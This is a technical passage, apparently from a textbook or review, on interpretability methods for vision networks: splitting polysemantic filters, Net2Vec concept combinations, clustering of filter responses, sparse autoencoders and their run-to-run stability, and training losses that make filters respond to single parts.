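One filter in a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. After the split, each new filter responded to one of them much as the original had and barely responded to the other. Hesse and colleagues then measured all the polysemantic filters in that layer on images they hadn't used for the split. On its intended class, the first new filter reached 114% of the original response on average, and the second reached 125%. On the other class, the averages were −9% and −21%. The third filter's average was close to zero.

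The method needs class labels, and it finds only mixtures that involve different classes. A filter that responds to both the heads and necks of horses would not be a candidate if it mattered only to the class "horse". Hesse and colleagues expect the method to work better in late layers, where the responses are more closely related to classes.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It collects the positions where a filter responds most strongly, rather than whole images. Several positions can come from the same photograph, so a head and a neck in one picture can end up in different groups. It clusters the contributions with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and leaves out ambiguous ones. HDBSCAN also determines the number of groups from the data, whereas PURE and the explanatory graph use a fixed number.

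Each group becomes a subunit. If a lower filter matters clearly more for one group than for the others, that group's subunit gets the whole weight of the connection. If it matters clearly more for several groups than for the rest, their subunits split the weight equally. If no group stands out, all the subunits split it equally. Suppose a filter has weights of 2, 1 and 3 for three lower filters. The first belongs to group A, the third to group B, and the second to neither. Subunit A gets the weights (2, 0.5, 0) and subunit B gets (0, 0.5, 3). For lower responses of (1, 2, 0), the original filter gives 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 4. Subunit A gives 3 and subunit B gives 1, which add up to 4.

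Subunit B responds weakly here because it has half of the shared connection, even though nothing specific to its group is present. Dividing the weights at random would also preserve the exact sum, so evidence that a split is meaningful has to come from what the subunits respond to.

Bağcı and colleagues measured this mainly in DINOv2, an image transformer rather than a CNN. A score for how similar a neuron's strongest inputs are rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits. A second score, for how well a single concept predicts a neuron's responses across the whole image collection, including the weaker ones, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. The best scores among the other methods tested were 56.9 and 33.0, both from sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features for a whole layer. When the researchers instead used three vision-language models to rate the neurons' top images,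 the subunits came second to a simpler factorization method. That method lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%, while splitting neurons into subunits left it unchanged.

The second score is more direct evidence about the full-range claim than anything in PURE, and it suggests that splitting also helps for responses below the peaks. But the method still chooses the groups from strong responses, so a pattern that appears only in weak responses won't get its own subunit.

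Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether the subunits are useful for changing what a model does. In an image-captioning system, they suppressed the subunits that contributed most to recognising a given object, such as a cake. Among interventions that removed the object from captions equally often, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other objects than intervening on the original neurons or on sparse autoencoders.

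The subunits of different filters can encode the same concept, because the method splits each filter separately. The method also applies only to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it can't split the 3×3 filters of VGG-16, for which Zhang and colleagues built their most stable graphs.

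## Representing a concept by many filters together

Splitting filters one at a time can leave a concept spread over the subunits of several filters. Researchers have also started with a concept and looked for the combination of filters that best represents it. As in superposition, such a combination corresponds to a direction in the space of filter responses, and it can distinguish concepts that activate the same mixed filter.

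### One weight per filter

*Net2Vec*, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, learns such combinations from labels. It uses Network Dissection's image collection, in which 682 concepts have outlines, and mainly studies an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. As in Network Dissection, each filter *k* has a threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of its responses exceed. For each concept, the method learns one weight wₖ per filter and calculates, at every position,

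M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ is the filter's response, and the square bracket is 1 if the response exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The method marks the position if this number is above ½, which happens exactly when the sum is positive.

Suppose filter A responds strongly to heads and tails, and filter B only to tails. With a weight of 1 for A and −2 for B, the sum is 1 on a head and 1 − 2 = −1 on a tail, so the combination marks only heads. However, the formula can't implement Simon and Rodner's idea of looking for places where two mixed filters respond together, because it has no constant term. A filter with a positive weight therefore marks a position on its own unless a filter with a negative weight also responds there.

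A second version predicts whether a photograph contains the concept. It averages each filter's responses over all positions, multiplies the averages by learned weights, adds a constant and applies σ. It also works for scenes and textures, which have no outlines, and it keeps the weaker responses.

Fong and Vedaldi compared both versions with the best single filter for each concept, which they chose on one set of photographs and scored on another. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the single filter for 75.7% of concepts when outlining and for 88.1% when classifying. Even for colours, some combinations were up to four times as good as a single filter. The combination did worse mostly on concepts with few training photographs, for which the weights overfitted, or on objects that cover less than 1% of an image.

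The outlining test favours combinations because a single filter marks only 0.5% of all positions, so it can't cover a large object even if it detects that object well. A combination can mark several times as much. The classification test avoids this problem, but a classifier for "pillow" can use a filter that detects beds, since pillows and beds usually occur in the same photographs. The classifier's success then doesn't show that the bed filter encodes pillows. Each weakness affects only one test, so the two tests together are good evidence against the claim that the network encodes a concept in one filter alone.

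### How many filters and how many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the filters with the largest weights and learning new weights for them. Classification came close to its best performance with about 15 filters for scenes and 50 for most other types of concept. Outlining worked best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The high number for colours may partly reflect the threshold, because colours often cover large areas.

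These numbers also depend on how well the learning works. With more than eight filters, the outlines of parts got worse, although the method could have given the extra filters a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable training.

They then assigned every concept to its best single filter and counted how many concepts shared each filter. About 15% of conv1 filters were the best for at least 20 concepts when outlining and at least 30 when classifying. Many filters in most layers weren't the best for any concept. Some sharing is inevitable with 682 concepts and 256 conv5 filters, because every concept has a best filter even if that filter detects it badly. A shared filter may also encode one broader concept. For example, one conv5 filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

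Single filters show a clearer weakness on individual photographs. For many photographs of dogs, the best dog filter has an IoU of zero, often because none of its responses exceeds the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore propose showing examples from the whole range of scores instead of only the highest-scoring ones. They sorted the photographs with nonzero scores and picked one from each tenth of the range. For dogs and aeroplanes, the combinations of filters produced recognisable outlines for most of the low-scoring photographs, while the single filters did so only for the high-scoring ones.

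The weights of each concept form a vector, so comparing two vectors shows how similarly the network represents the two concepts. In the outlining task, the nearest concepts to "dog" are "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, and "horse", with 0.73. These similarities may partly reflect the method, which learns and scores each outline only on photographs that contain the concept. A dog combination that also marks cats therefore incurs no penalty in photographs without dogs. In the classification task, where half of the training examples lack the concept, the nearest concepts to "dog" are "muzzle" and "paw".

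The vectors also allow a kind of arithmetic. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gives a vector whose nearest concept is "sky". The similarity is only 0.17, about what one would expect from the closest of 682 random directions in 256 dimensions. The match with "sky" is still striking, but a few chosen examples can't show how often such arithmetic works.

### Choosing filters for each photograph

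Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, choose a subset of feature maps instead of learning weights. They use deconvolution to trace a map's responses back to the pixels that caused them. They then score a set of maps by the IoU between all the pixels the set covers and the outline of the concept.

Trying every subset of 256 maps is impossible, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the map that raises the score most. It stops when the best addition would raise the score by no more than 0.01. Suppose a bed covers 100 pixels. The first map covers 50 of them and 10 others, so the score is 50/110 = 0.45. A second map adds 30 bed pixels and 5 others, which raises the score to 80/115 = 0.70. The best remaining map would add 5 bed pixels and 10 others, lowering the score to 85/125 = 0.68, so the algorithm stops at two maps. The algorithm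 favours maps that cover different parts of the bed.

Xie and colleagues applied the algorithm to 800 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The average score over 370 concepts was 0.315. In one bedroom photograph, the bed scored 0.80, a chair 0.29 and the stairs 0.23.

These scores aren't comparable to those of a detector. The algorithm chooses a new subset for every photograph, using the object's outline in that photograph. It can therefore represent beds by different maps in different rooms, and neither subset would necessarily find a bed in a third room. *Net2Vec* uses the same weights for all photographs and scores those weights on new ones, so it is the stronger test of whether a network has a consistent code for beds.

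### Clustering the responses of all filters

Labels limit both methods to concepts that someone has outlined or named. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for parts without part labels. They ran cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time, such as cars, through a VGG-16 and recorded the responses of all filters in a layer at many positions, with one vector per position. They scaled each vector to length 1 and grouped similar vectors with k-means. Each cluster, which they call a visual concept, represents the image patches whose vectors belong to it. After merging similar clusters, they had 176 for cars in the layer pool4, which has 512 filters.

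Wang and colleagues report that roughly 70% of the clusters were "tight", meaning that their patches looked alike, compared with roughly 30% of single filters. They judged this by looking at both the very best matches and random patches from the top 500. The random patches make this a better test than one based only on the strongest responses. They also averaged the 500 patches, which gave sharper pictures for the clusters they show than for the filters. But they describe no independent raters and no rule for when patches count as alike, so the two percentages are only impressions.

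Their detection results provide firmer evidence. They treated each cluster as a part detector whose score is higher the closer a response vector is to the cluster's centre. They then compared the best cluster for each part with the best single filter, using photographs in which annotators had marked many more parts than usual. A detection counts as correct if it is close enough to the part, for example within 56 pixels in a photograph whose shorter side is 224 pixels. The table shows the mean average precision over all parts:

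| Vehicle | Best single filter | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 75% | 83% |
| Motorbike | 53% | 67% |
| Bus | 43% | 53% |
| Car | 36% | 53% |
| Aeroplane | 28% | 37% |

The clusters scored higher than the single filters, although there were fewer of them to choose from. In a separate test with keypoints on cars, even 64 clusters reached 40%, compared with 38% for the single filters. A linear classifier trained on labelled keypoints reached 58%, so the response vectors contain more information about parts than the clusters capture. The comparison favours the clusters in one way, because Wang and colleagues learned them from photographs of only the type of vehicle being tested, while the filters were trained to help distinguish 1,000 categories.

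Scaling the vectors to length 1 was essential to the clusters' performance, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a vector's direction, not its length, carries the visual information. Even with many filters, a cluster doesn't always represent a single part. Many respond to two or three parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, and others respond to background such as sky or railway tracks.

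Researchers have also clustered the filters themselves. Xiao and colleagues did this using the filters' weights. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, describe each feature map by the location of its strongest response in every photograph, and group maps whose locations match. In both methods, each filter belongs to only one group, even if it responds to several parts.

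### Sparse autoencoders

K-means assigns each position to a single cluster, so a position showing a muddy wheel either needs a separate cluster for muddy wheels or is represented without the mud. Sparse autoencoders, currently the most widely used method of this kind, can represent the position as a wheel plus mud.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat k-means and sparse autoencoders as forms of dictionary learning. Both methods reconstruct a response vector as a weighted sum of directions from a list, called a dictionary, but they differ in the weights they allow. For each vector, k-means uses one direction with a weight of 1, while a sparse autoencoder uses a few directions.

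A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the stored responses of the network they want to understand, which stays unchanged. Let *x* be the response vector at one position. The first half, the encoder, calculates a value for each feature *i*:

fᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(eᵢ · *x* + cᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, uses these values to reconstruct the vector:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ fᵢ(*x*) dᵢ

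where dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and *b* to make the loss as small as possible over many positions:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(*x*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the original response. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large values and drives most of them to zero. Many implementations fix the length of the directions. Otherwise, training could double dᵢ and halve fᵢ, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. TopK, a common variant, keeps only the *k* largest values instead of using a penalty.

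The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the layer has filters. A layer with 768 filters might get a dictionary of 3,072 or 12,288 features. Each feature has a value at every position, so it has its own map. Researchers can therefore use features instead of filters as the units they name, visualise or compare with labelled outlines.

The earlier two-filter code for heads (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and legs (0.71, 0.71) shows how the penalty works. The autoencoder could reconstruct the responses to a leg exactly, either as a leg with a value of 1 or as a head and a wheel with values of 0.71 each. The values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so the penalty favours the leg. If a head and a wheel appear together, the responses are (1, 1). The penalty again favours a leg, this time wrongly, because the leg's value would be 1.41, while the values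 for a head and a wheel would add up to 2. A sparse autoencoder therefore works best when patterns rarely occur together, which is also when superposition is useful.

*From Approximation to Emergence* states that if two features always occur together in the training data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The heads and necks of horses usually appear in the same photographs, but the autoencoder receives one position at a time, so it can learn separate features for them if they produce different responses at different positions.

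### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues had studied filter by filter. She trained them on 5 billion response vectors from ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had filters. To avoid judging features only by their strongest responses, she looked at images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum response.

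Earlier work had found filters in this network that detect curves at particular orientations, with gaps between the orientations. Gorton tested the new features on artificial curves and found that some match the known filters and others fill several of the gaps. The network therefore represented the orientations in those gaps with combinations of filters, which could not have been found by examining one filter at a time.

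Some mixed filters also split into simpler features. One filter detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one for fur. Another filter, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

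Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested how common they are. She sampled strong responses more often to save computing time, so the training data contained fewer of the weak responses in which other patterns may appear. The results also come from early layers, while mixing is more common in later ones.

InceptionV1 divides a layer into branches with windows of different sizes. She had trained some autoencoders on one branch because she expected each feature to stay within it. But when she trained on all branches, even the most concentrated feature in one layer had only about 80% of its weight on the expected branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers. A dictionary for one branch or layer captures only part of a feature spread that widely.

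### Agreement between runs

If the features are properties of the network, two autoencoders trained on the same responses should find the same ones. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the directions of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They call the resulting average "stability", and it is 1 for identical dictionaries. The table shows their results for DINOv2, an image transformer, with dictionaries of 2,000 features. The reconstruction score is R², the share of the variation in the responses that the dictionary reproduces. The two factorization methods are older forms of dictionary learning.

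| Method | Reconstruction (R²) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex factorization | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts remain in the second run and the other half are new. They found a similar pattern when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data.

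The last method in the table, the archetypal autoencoder, is their proposal. It requires each direction to be a weighted average of typical response vectors, which they find with k-means. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from this average. The method seemed to combine accurate reconstruction with stable features, and it also did better on ResNet-50, a CNN. In one test, they made collages of four objects each and checked whether they could use a feature's value to detect a given object. The archetypal autoencoder was 96% accurate and TopK 82%. Since the collages drew on 9 to 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so TopK did little better than the top of that range.

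Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes from the starting point. Every archetypal run begins with the same k-means centres as its dictionary, so the runs agree perfectly before training starts. They gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting dictionary and trained it on DINOv2's responses to photographs of rabbits. The distance here is 1 minus the average similarity, so lower values mean more agreement:

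| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, fixed start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| TopK, fixed start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary autoencoder with the fixed start was the most stable, so the archetypal constraint isn't necessary for stability. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish agreement at the end of training from convergence, in which runs with different starting points approach the same solution. Only convergence is evidence that the data determine the features. Archetypal runs with random starts converged more slowly than ordinary ones, but they tested this on a language model. Their vision experiment uses a single class of photographs, and they didn't test whether the advantage on the collages also comes from the starting point.

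Other researchers have tried to improve convergence. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give theoretical reasons for the instability and report that small changes to TopK lower reconstruction error and improve stability. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder, which has to calculate all the values in one step.

In the two-filter code, for example, an encoder for the leg feature should return zero for any head, (*s*, 0), and for any wheel, (0, *s*), however strong. A single ReLU can do this for every strength only if neither filter has a positive weight, but then its output can't grow with the strength of a leg. Choi and colleagues remove the encoder and search for the best values for each response vector separately. They then use these values to improve the dictionary, and repeat both steps. They also remove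 the penalty's bias, which makes all the values too small, and discourage features that respond together from pointing in almost the same direction.

To check that the encoder matters, they created artificial data from 3,072 known directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found the directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the directions it had found and searching for better values raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the ordinary autoencoder got the directions wrong as well as the values, and its average similarity fell to 0.37. The new method recovered both the directions and the values almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

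The gains are smaller on real networks. The directions found in different runs had an average similarity of 0.84 across two vision and two language models. This is 17.6% above the average of six other methods, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The values at matched features agreed 13.3% better than they did with the best other method. The similarity was 0.78 for a dictionary of 12,288 features on the vision model CLIP.

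The similarity measure can also mislead, because a dictionary can become more consistent while describing less. Removing the rule against near-identical directions raised the similarity on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85 but left 5,564 duplicates in the dictionary. On the artificial data, methods that gave more consistent results across runs also tended to find the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Choi and colleagues use this to justify measuring consistency when the true features are unknown, but they acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove a dictionary correct. They tested only transformers, and their method needs more computing time than an ordinary autoencoder.

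### Larger dictionaries

The features in a dictionary also depend on how many the researcher allows. In a CLIP dictionary with 3,072 features, Choi and colleagues found one for golden retrievers. In a dictionary with 12,288, six features pointed in similar directions to the golden retriever feature, and they responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The larger dictionary also allowed about four times as many features to be active at once, so its size may not be the only cause of the difference.

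Ordinary sparse autoencoders kept almost the same retriever feature at both dictionary sizes, with similarities of 0.98 and 0.99. The method that agrees best across runs therefore changes more with dictionary size than ordinary sparse autoencoders do. This is a problem for counting a network's concepts, because the count depends on a number chosen in advance, as it does with the explanatory graph.

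It is less of a problem for retrieval, because "golden retriever" and "golden retriever's muzzle" can both be correct descriptions at different levels of detail. Someone locating parts needs the larger dictionary, while someone looking for dogs may prefer the smaller one. Choi and colleagues also clustered the features of the large dictionary and found that cluster sizes had a rank correlation of 0.95 between runs, compared with 0.22 for another method. So at a fixed size, much of the dictionary's structure is reproducible. This reasoning applies less well to changes in the training data, because a concept missing from the photographs can't get a feature.

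### Scoring the features

A dictionary can reconstruct responses well and agree across runs without its features being easy to understand. Bağcı and colleagues showed only that the features are more uniform than single neurons at their peaks. Choi and colleagues tested how well single features identify the classes in six collections of photographs. With CLIP, the best feature for each class had a mean average precision of 0.52 with their method and 0.48 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but only 0.24 with Nelson and colleagues' more stable variant.

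In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from research on language models. A captioning program describes small patches of photographs. A language model receives the descriptions from five photographs that strongly activate a feature, together with the feature's values, and proposes what the feature detects. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the feature's values in ten other photographs, five with strong responses and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

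Common measures of dictionary quality, such as reconstruction, sparsity and how much the directions overlap, did not correlate with this score or with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that features are interpretable. Their own score can be low for a feature that a person would recognise at once, if it responds to a shape or texture that captions rarely mention. Half of the test photographs have strong responses, and most of the random ones probably have weak responses or none, so the score provides little information about the middle of a feature's range.

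### Whether the network uses the concept

Even a clear and stable direction may not affect the network's decisions. *Net2Vec* learns its weights from labels that the classifier was not trained on, so its success shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that later layers use it. In the earlier example with dogs and a maze, a probe trained on sky labels would find sky in the lower layer, even though the filter above gives it a weight of zero.

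Xie and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. Across the 16 kinds of scene, the average recognition score of the concepts had a correlation of only 0.187 with the network's accuracy. Floors and ceilings in airport terminals scored well, at 0.59 and 0.56, but the network classified these scenes poorly, presumably because most indoor scenes have floors and ceilings. With only 16 kinds of scene, such a weak correlation is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The subsets were also chosen using the outlines rather than how the network used the maps, so this evidence is only suggestive.

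A sparse autoencoder also learns to reproduce responses whether or not later layers use them, so learning features without labels doesn't answer the objection. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) answers it better by treating each feature as a hypothesis and testing it with a controlled intervention. A dictionary makes this easy, because one can remove feature *i* by subtracting fᵢ(*x*)dᵢ from the response vector at every position and then run the rest of the network. If the "wheel" feature matters for recognising cars, the score for "car" should fall.

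Such a test also has to include other images, as with the ablation of whole filters. Photographs of bicycles, which have wheels but usually no large headlights, and of cars with hidden wheels would help distinguish a pure wheel feature from one that also encodes headlights.

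## Training filters to respond to one part

The methods for splitting and combining filters start from an already trained network. Several researchers have instead changed the training, often by adding a term to the classification loss that favours purer filters.

### One peak per map

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in a high convolutional layer to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without anyone labelling parts. They describe the feature maps they want with templates. If a map is *n* positions wide, there are *n*² positive templates, one for each position where the part could be. A positive template has its highest value at that position and falls with the distance *d*, counted in horizontal and vertical steps:

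t = τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

The constant τ only sets the scale. For photographs of other categories there is one negative template, which has the value −τ everywhere.

To measure how well a map *x* fits a template *T*, one multiplies each response by the template's value at the same position and adds up the products. If *F* is this sum, the model gives the map the probability

p(x | T) = exp(F) / Z_T

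where Z_T is the total of exp(F) over all the filter's maps. The filter loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x | T) · log[p(x | T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much a map reduces uncertainty about which template it belongs to. It is high when each map clearly fits one template and the maps of different photographs fit different ones. The published settings give all *n*² + 1 templates equal prior probability.

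### Why a second peak is penalised

If τ is 1, a positive template on a 4×4 grid is 1 at the part's position, 0 directly beside, above and below it, and −1 everywhere else. Suppose a filter responds to a horse's head in one corner of the grid and sometimes also to a leg in the opposite corner. The table shows how well three maps fit the templates. The probabilities are calculated on the assumption that Z_T is the same for every template.

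| Responses | Fit, template at head | Fit, template at leg | Fit, negative template | Probability of head template | Probability of leg template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 96% | 0% |
| Head 4, leg 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 94% | 2% |
| Head 4, leg 4 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 48% | 48% |

If a map has two equal peaks, it could belong to either of two templates, so the mutual information falls and the loss rises. A lower second peak hardly changes the probabilities, but training still weakens it. For each map of the filter's own category, the method uses the template at the map's highest peak and changes each response roughly in proportion to the template's value at that position. The value at the leg's position is −1, so the response there falls. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, gives this as the reason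 the lowest value is −1 and not 0.

The method assigns each filter to the category whose photographs activate it most. For photographs of other categories, it uses the negative template, which lowers activations across the filter's whole map. This helps prevent one filter from responding to parts from different categories, such as cats' faces and car fronts.

The loss allows a filter to mix parts in two ways. A filter can respond to parts that lie close together, because a template's values stay positive up to a quarter of the map's width from the peak. On a 13×13 map that is three positions, so a horse's head and neck may well fit under one peak. Zhang and colleagues accept this and mention filters that cover both. A filter can also respond to the head in some photographs and to the tail in others. Each of its maps then has a single peak and fits a positive template, so the loss penalises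 the filter only in photographs where it responds to both parts.

For every photograph, the network also applies a mask, which multiplies the map by the positive template centered on the highest peak and sets negative results to zero, so the next layer never receives a distant second peak. The mask uses a positive template even on photographs of other categories, because the category isn't known in advance.

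### Results with the filter loss

Zhang and colleagues applied the loss to the top convolutional layer of four networks and to a new layer added above it. They measured part interpretability with a stricter version of Network Dissection's test. A filter matches a part in a photograph if its strongest 0.5% of responses overlap the part with an IoU above 0.2, and its score is the share of photographs in which it matches the part it matches most often. They also measured location instability, the variation in the distance between a filter's peak response and annotated landmarks. The table compares ordinary networks with constrained ones on animals from the Pascal VOC collection. The first three measures come from networks that distinguish one kind of animal from other images, and the last comes from networks that distinguish six kinds of animal.

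| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy, one category (%) | Accuracy, six categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 | – |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 | 81.93 → 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 | 78.15 → 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 | 89.71 → 91.60 |

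Filters also responded more consistently to a single part in the networks for six categories. In VGG-16, part interpretability rose from 0.723 to 0.897 and location instability fell from 0.142 to 0.075.

For a single category, constraining the filters more than triples VGG-16's error rate, from 1.3% to 4.6%. With six categories, the constrained networks are more accurate than the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because clearer filters early in training make later learning easier. The constrained networks' extra layer is another possible reason, since the ordinary networks in the accuracy comparison don't have it.

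The extra layer itself lowers location instability. For a fairer comparison, the longer study added an ordinary layer to the ordinary networks. On bird photographs, this alone lowered VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, while the constrained network reached 0.076. The extra layer therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on bird photographs, and about a third on the Pascal VOC animals.

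### The mask and the loss

Part interpretability also favours the constrained networks because Zhang and colleagues measure it after the mask has removed distant peaks. To separate the effects of the mask and the filter loss, they trained networks with only the mask. In the top layer, adding the loss made almost no difference to location instability, which in VGG-16 was 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with both. The loss mattered more in the layer below, where instability was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both.

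The clearest evidence for the loss comes from the responses before masking. Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of a filter's total response lies near its highest peak, where the template is positive:

| Network | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 |
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 |

The positive area covers at most about an eighth of a map, so the responses are far more concentrated than they would be by chance. But even in the best network, 43% of the total response falls outside that area. The claim that all of a filter's responses share one concept holds in these networks largely because the mask deletes the responses that might contradict it.

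The loss also ties each filter more closely to one category. In a VGG-16 for six animal categories, the average peak response was 21 times as high on a filter's own category as on the others, compared with 11 times with the mask alone. In VGG-M, the ratio rose only from about 4 to 6.

### Filters tied to classes

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) restricts which classes each filter can help recognise, but not where in the image it responds. The network learns a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each pair of filter and class. In some passes over the training data, it multiplies each filter's response by the filter's gate for the photograph's true class. If a filter's gates are 1 for horses, 0.3 for cows and 0 for cars, a response of 5 counts as 5 on a horse, 1.5 on a cow and 0 on a car, so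 the network has to learn to recognise cars without this filter.

Every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class. A penalty applies when the sum of all the gates exceeds a fixed limit, which keeps most of them near zero. Training alternates gated passes with ordinary ones. After training, the network runs without gates because the class of a new photograph is unknown.

Removing filters shows that the gates change how the network works. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with gates above 0.5 for "plane" from a network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it no longer recognised planes. An ordinary network still did after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to planes. The gates bring the network closer to what the sole-carrier claim describes, but a group of filters, rather than a single one, carries each class.

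In Liang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the gated network reached 91.9% accuracy and the ordinary one 91.7%. On ImageNet, a gated ResNet-18 reached 67.8%, two points below the ordinary network, although they report that accuracy doesn't suffer. The gated ResNet-18 has 512 filters in its last layer for 1,000 classes, and the gates for an average class add up to only about 0.8. Zhang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with their own loss, since each category gets few filters when there are many categories.

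A filter that responds to every part of a horse and to nothing else satisfies the gates perfectly. The method therefore discourages filters that mix classes, such as cats and cars, but not filters that mix parts of one class, such as heads and necks. It also discourages useful detectors that several classes share. A filter that responds only to wheels needs open gates for cars, buses and bicycles, so it uses more of the gate total than a filter for one class.

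### Groups of filters

A template with one peak suits compact parts, but not sky, grass or an animal's whole body. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, drop the templates and sort the layer's filters into groups, each of which should represent one part or region of any shape. The similarity *s* of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps over all training photographs, plus 1. It is 2 for filters that respond identically, 1 for unrelated ones and 0 for opposite ones. The loss is

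−Σ_groups (sum of s within the group) / (sum of s between the group and all filters)

so it falls when filters resemble others in their group and differ from those outside it. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and sorting the filters again with spectral clustering.

The formula doesn't require each filter to respond to only one part. Two filters that both respond to heads and legs in the same places have a similarity of 2, just like two filters that respond only to heads. To test whether the groups represent single parts, Shen and colleagues calculated how much of each filter's response area fell on each of a few labelled regions, such as a bird's head, torso, legs and tail and the background. The entropy of these shares is 0 if the whole area lies on one region and higher if it spreads over several. They repeated this for many response thresholds, and compared networks at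 thresholds where the filters covered the same proportion of the photographs. The grouped filters were more consistent than both ordinary filters and filters trained with the one-peak loss.

Ordinary filters scored close to a baseline of randomly shuffled feature maps. Network Dissection finds many detectors in such networks, but it uses only the strongest 0.5% of responses. Shen and colleagues lowered the threshold until the filters covered large parts of the photographs. The result is further evidence that a filter's strongest responses look more specific to one concept than its full range of responses.

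Groups cost less accuracy than the one-peak loss when a network recognises a single kind of animal:

| Accuracy on Pascal VOC animals, one category (%) | Ordinary | One-peak loss | Filter groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |

With six categories, VGG-16 did worse with groups (87.51%) than without them (89.71%), while DenseNet-121 did slightly better with them. Groups also reduce the variety of patterns in a layer. Shen and colleagues used only five groups in the networks for a single kind of animal, so a layer with hundreds of filters represents about five patterns, with small variations within each group. They used 16 groups in the networks for six categories.

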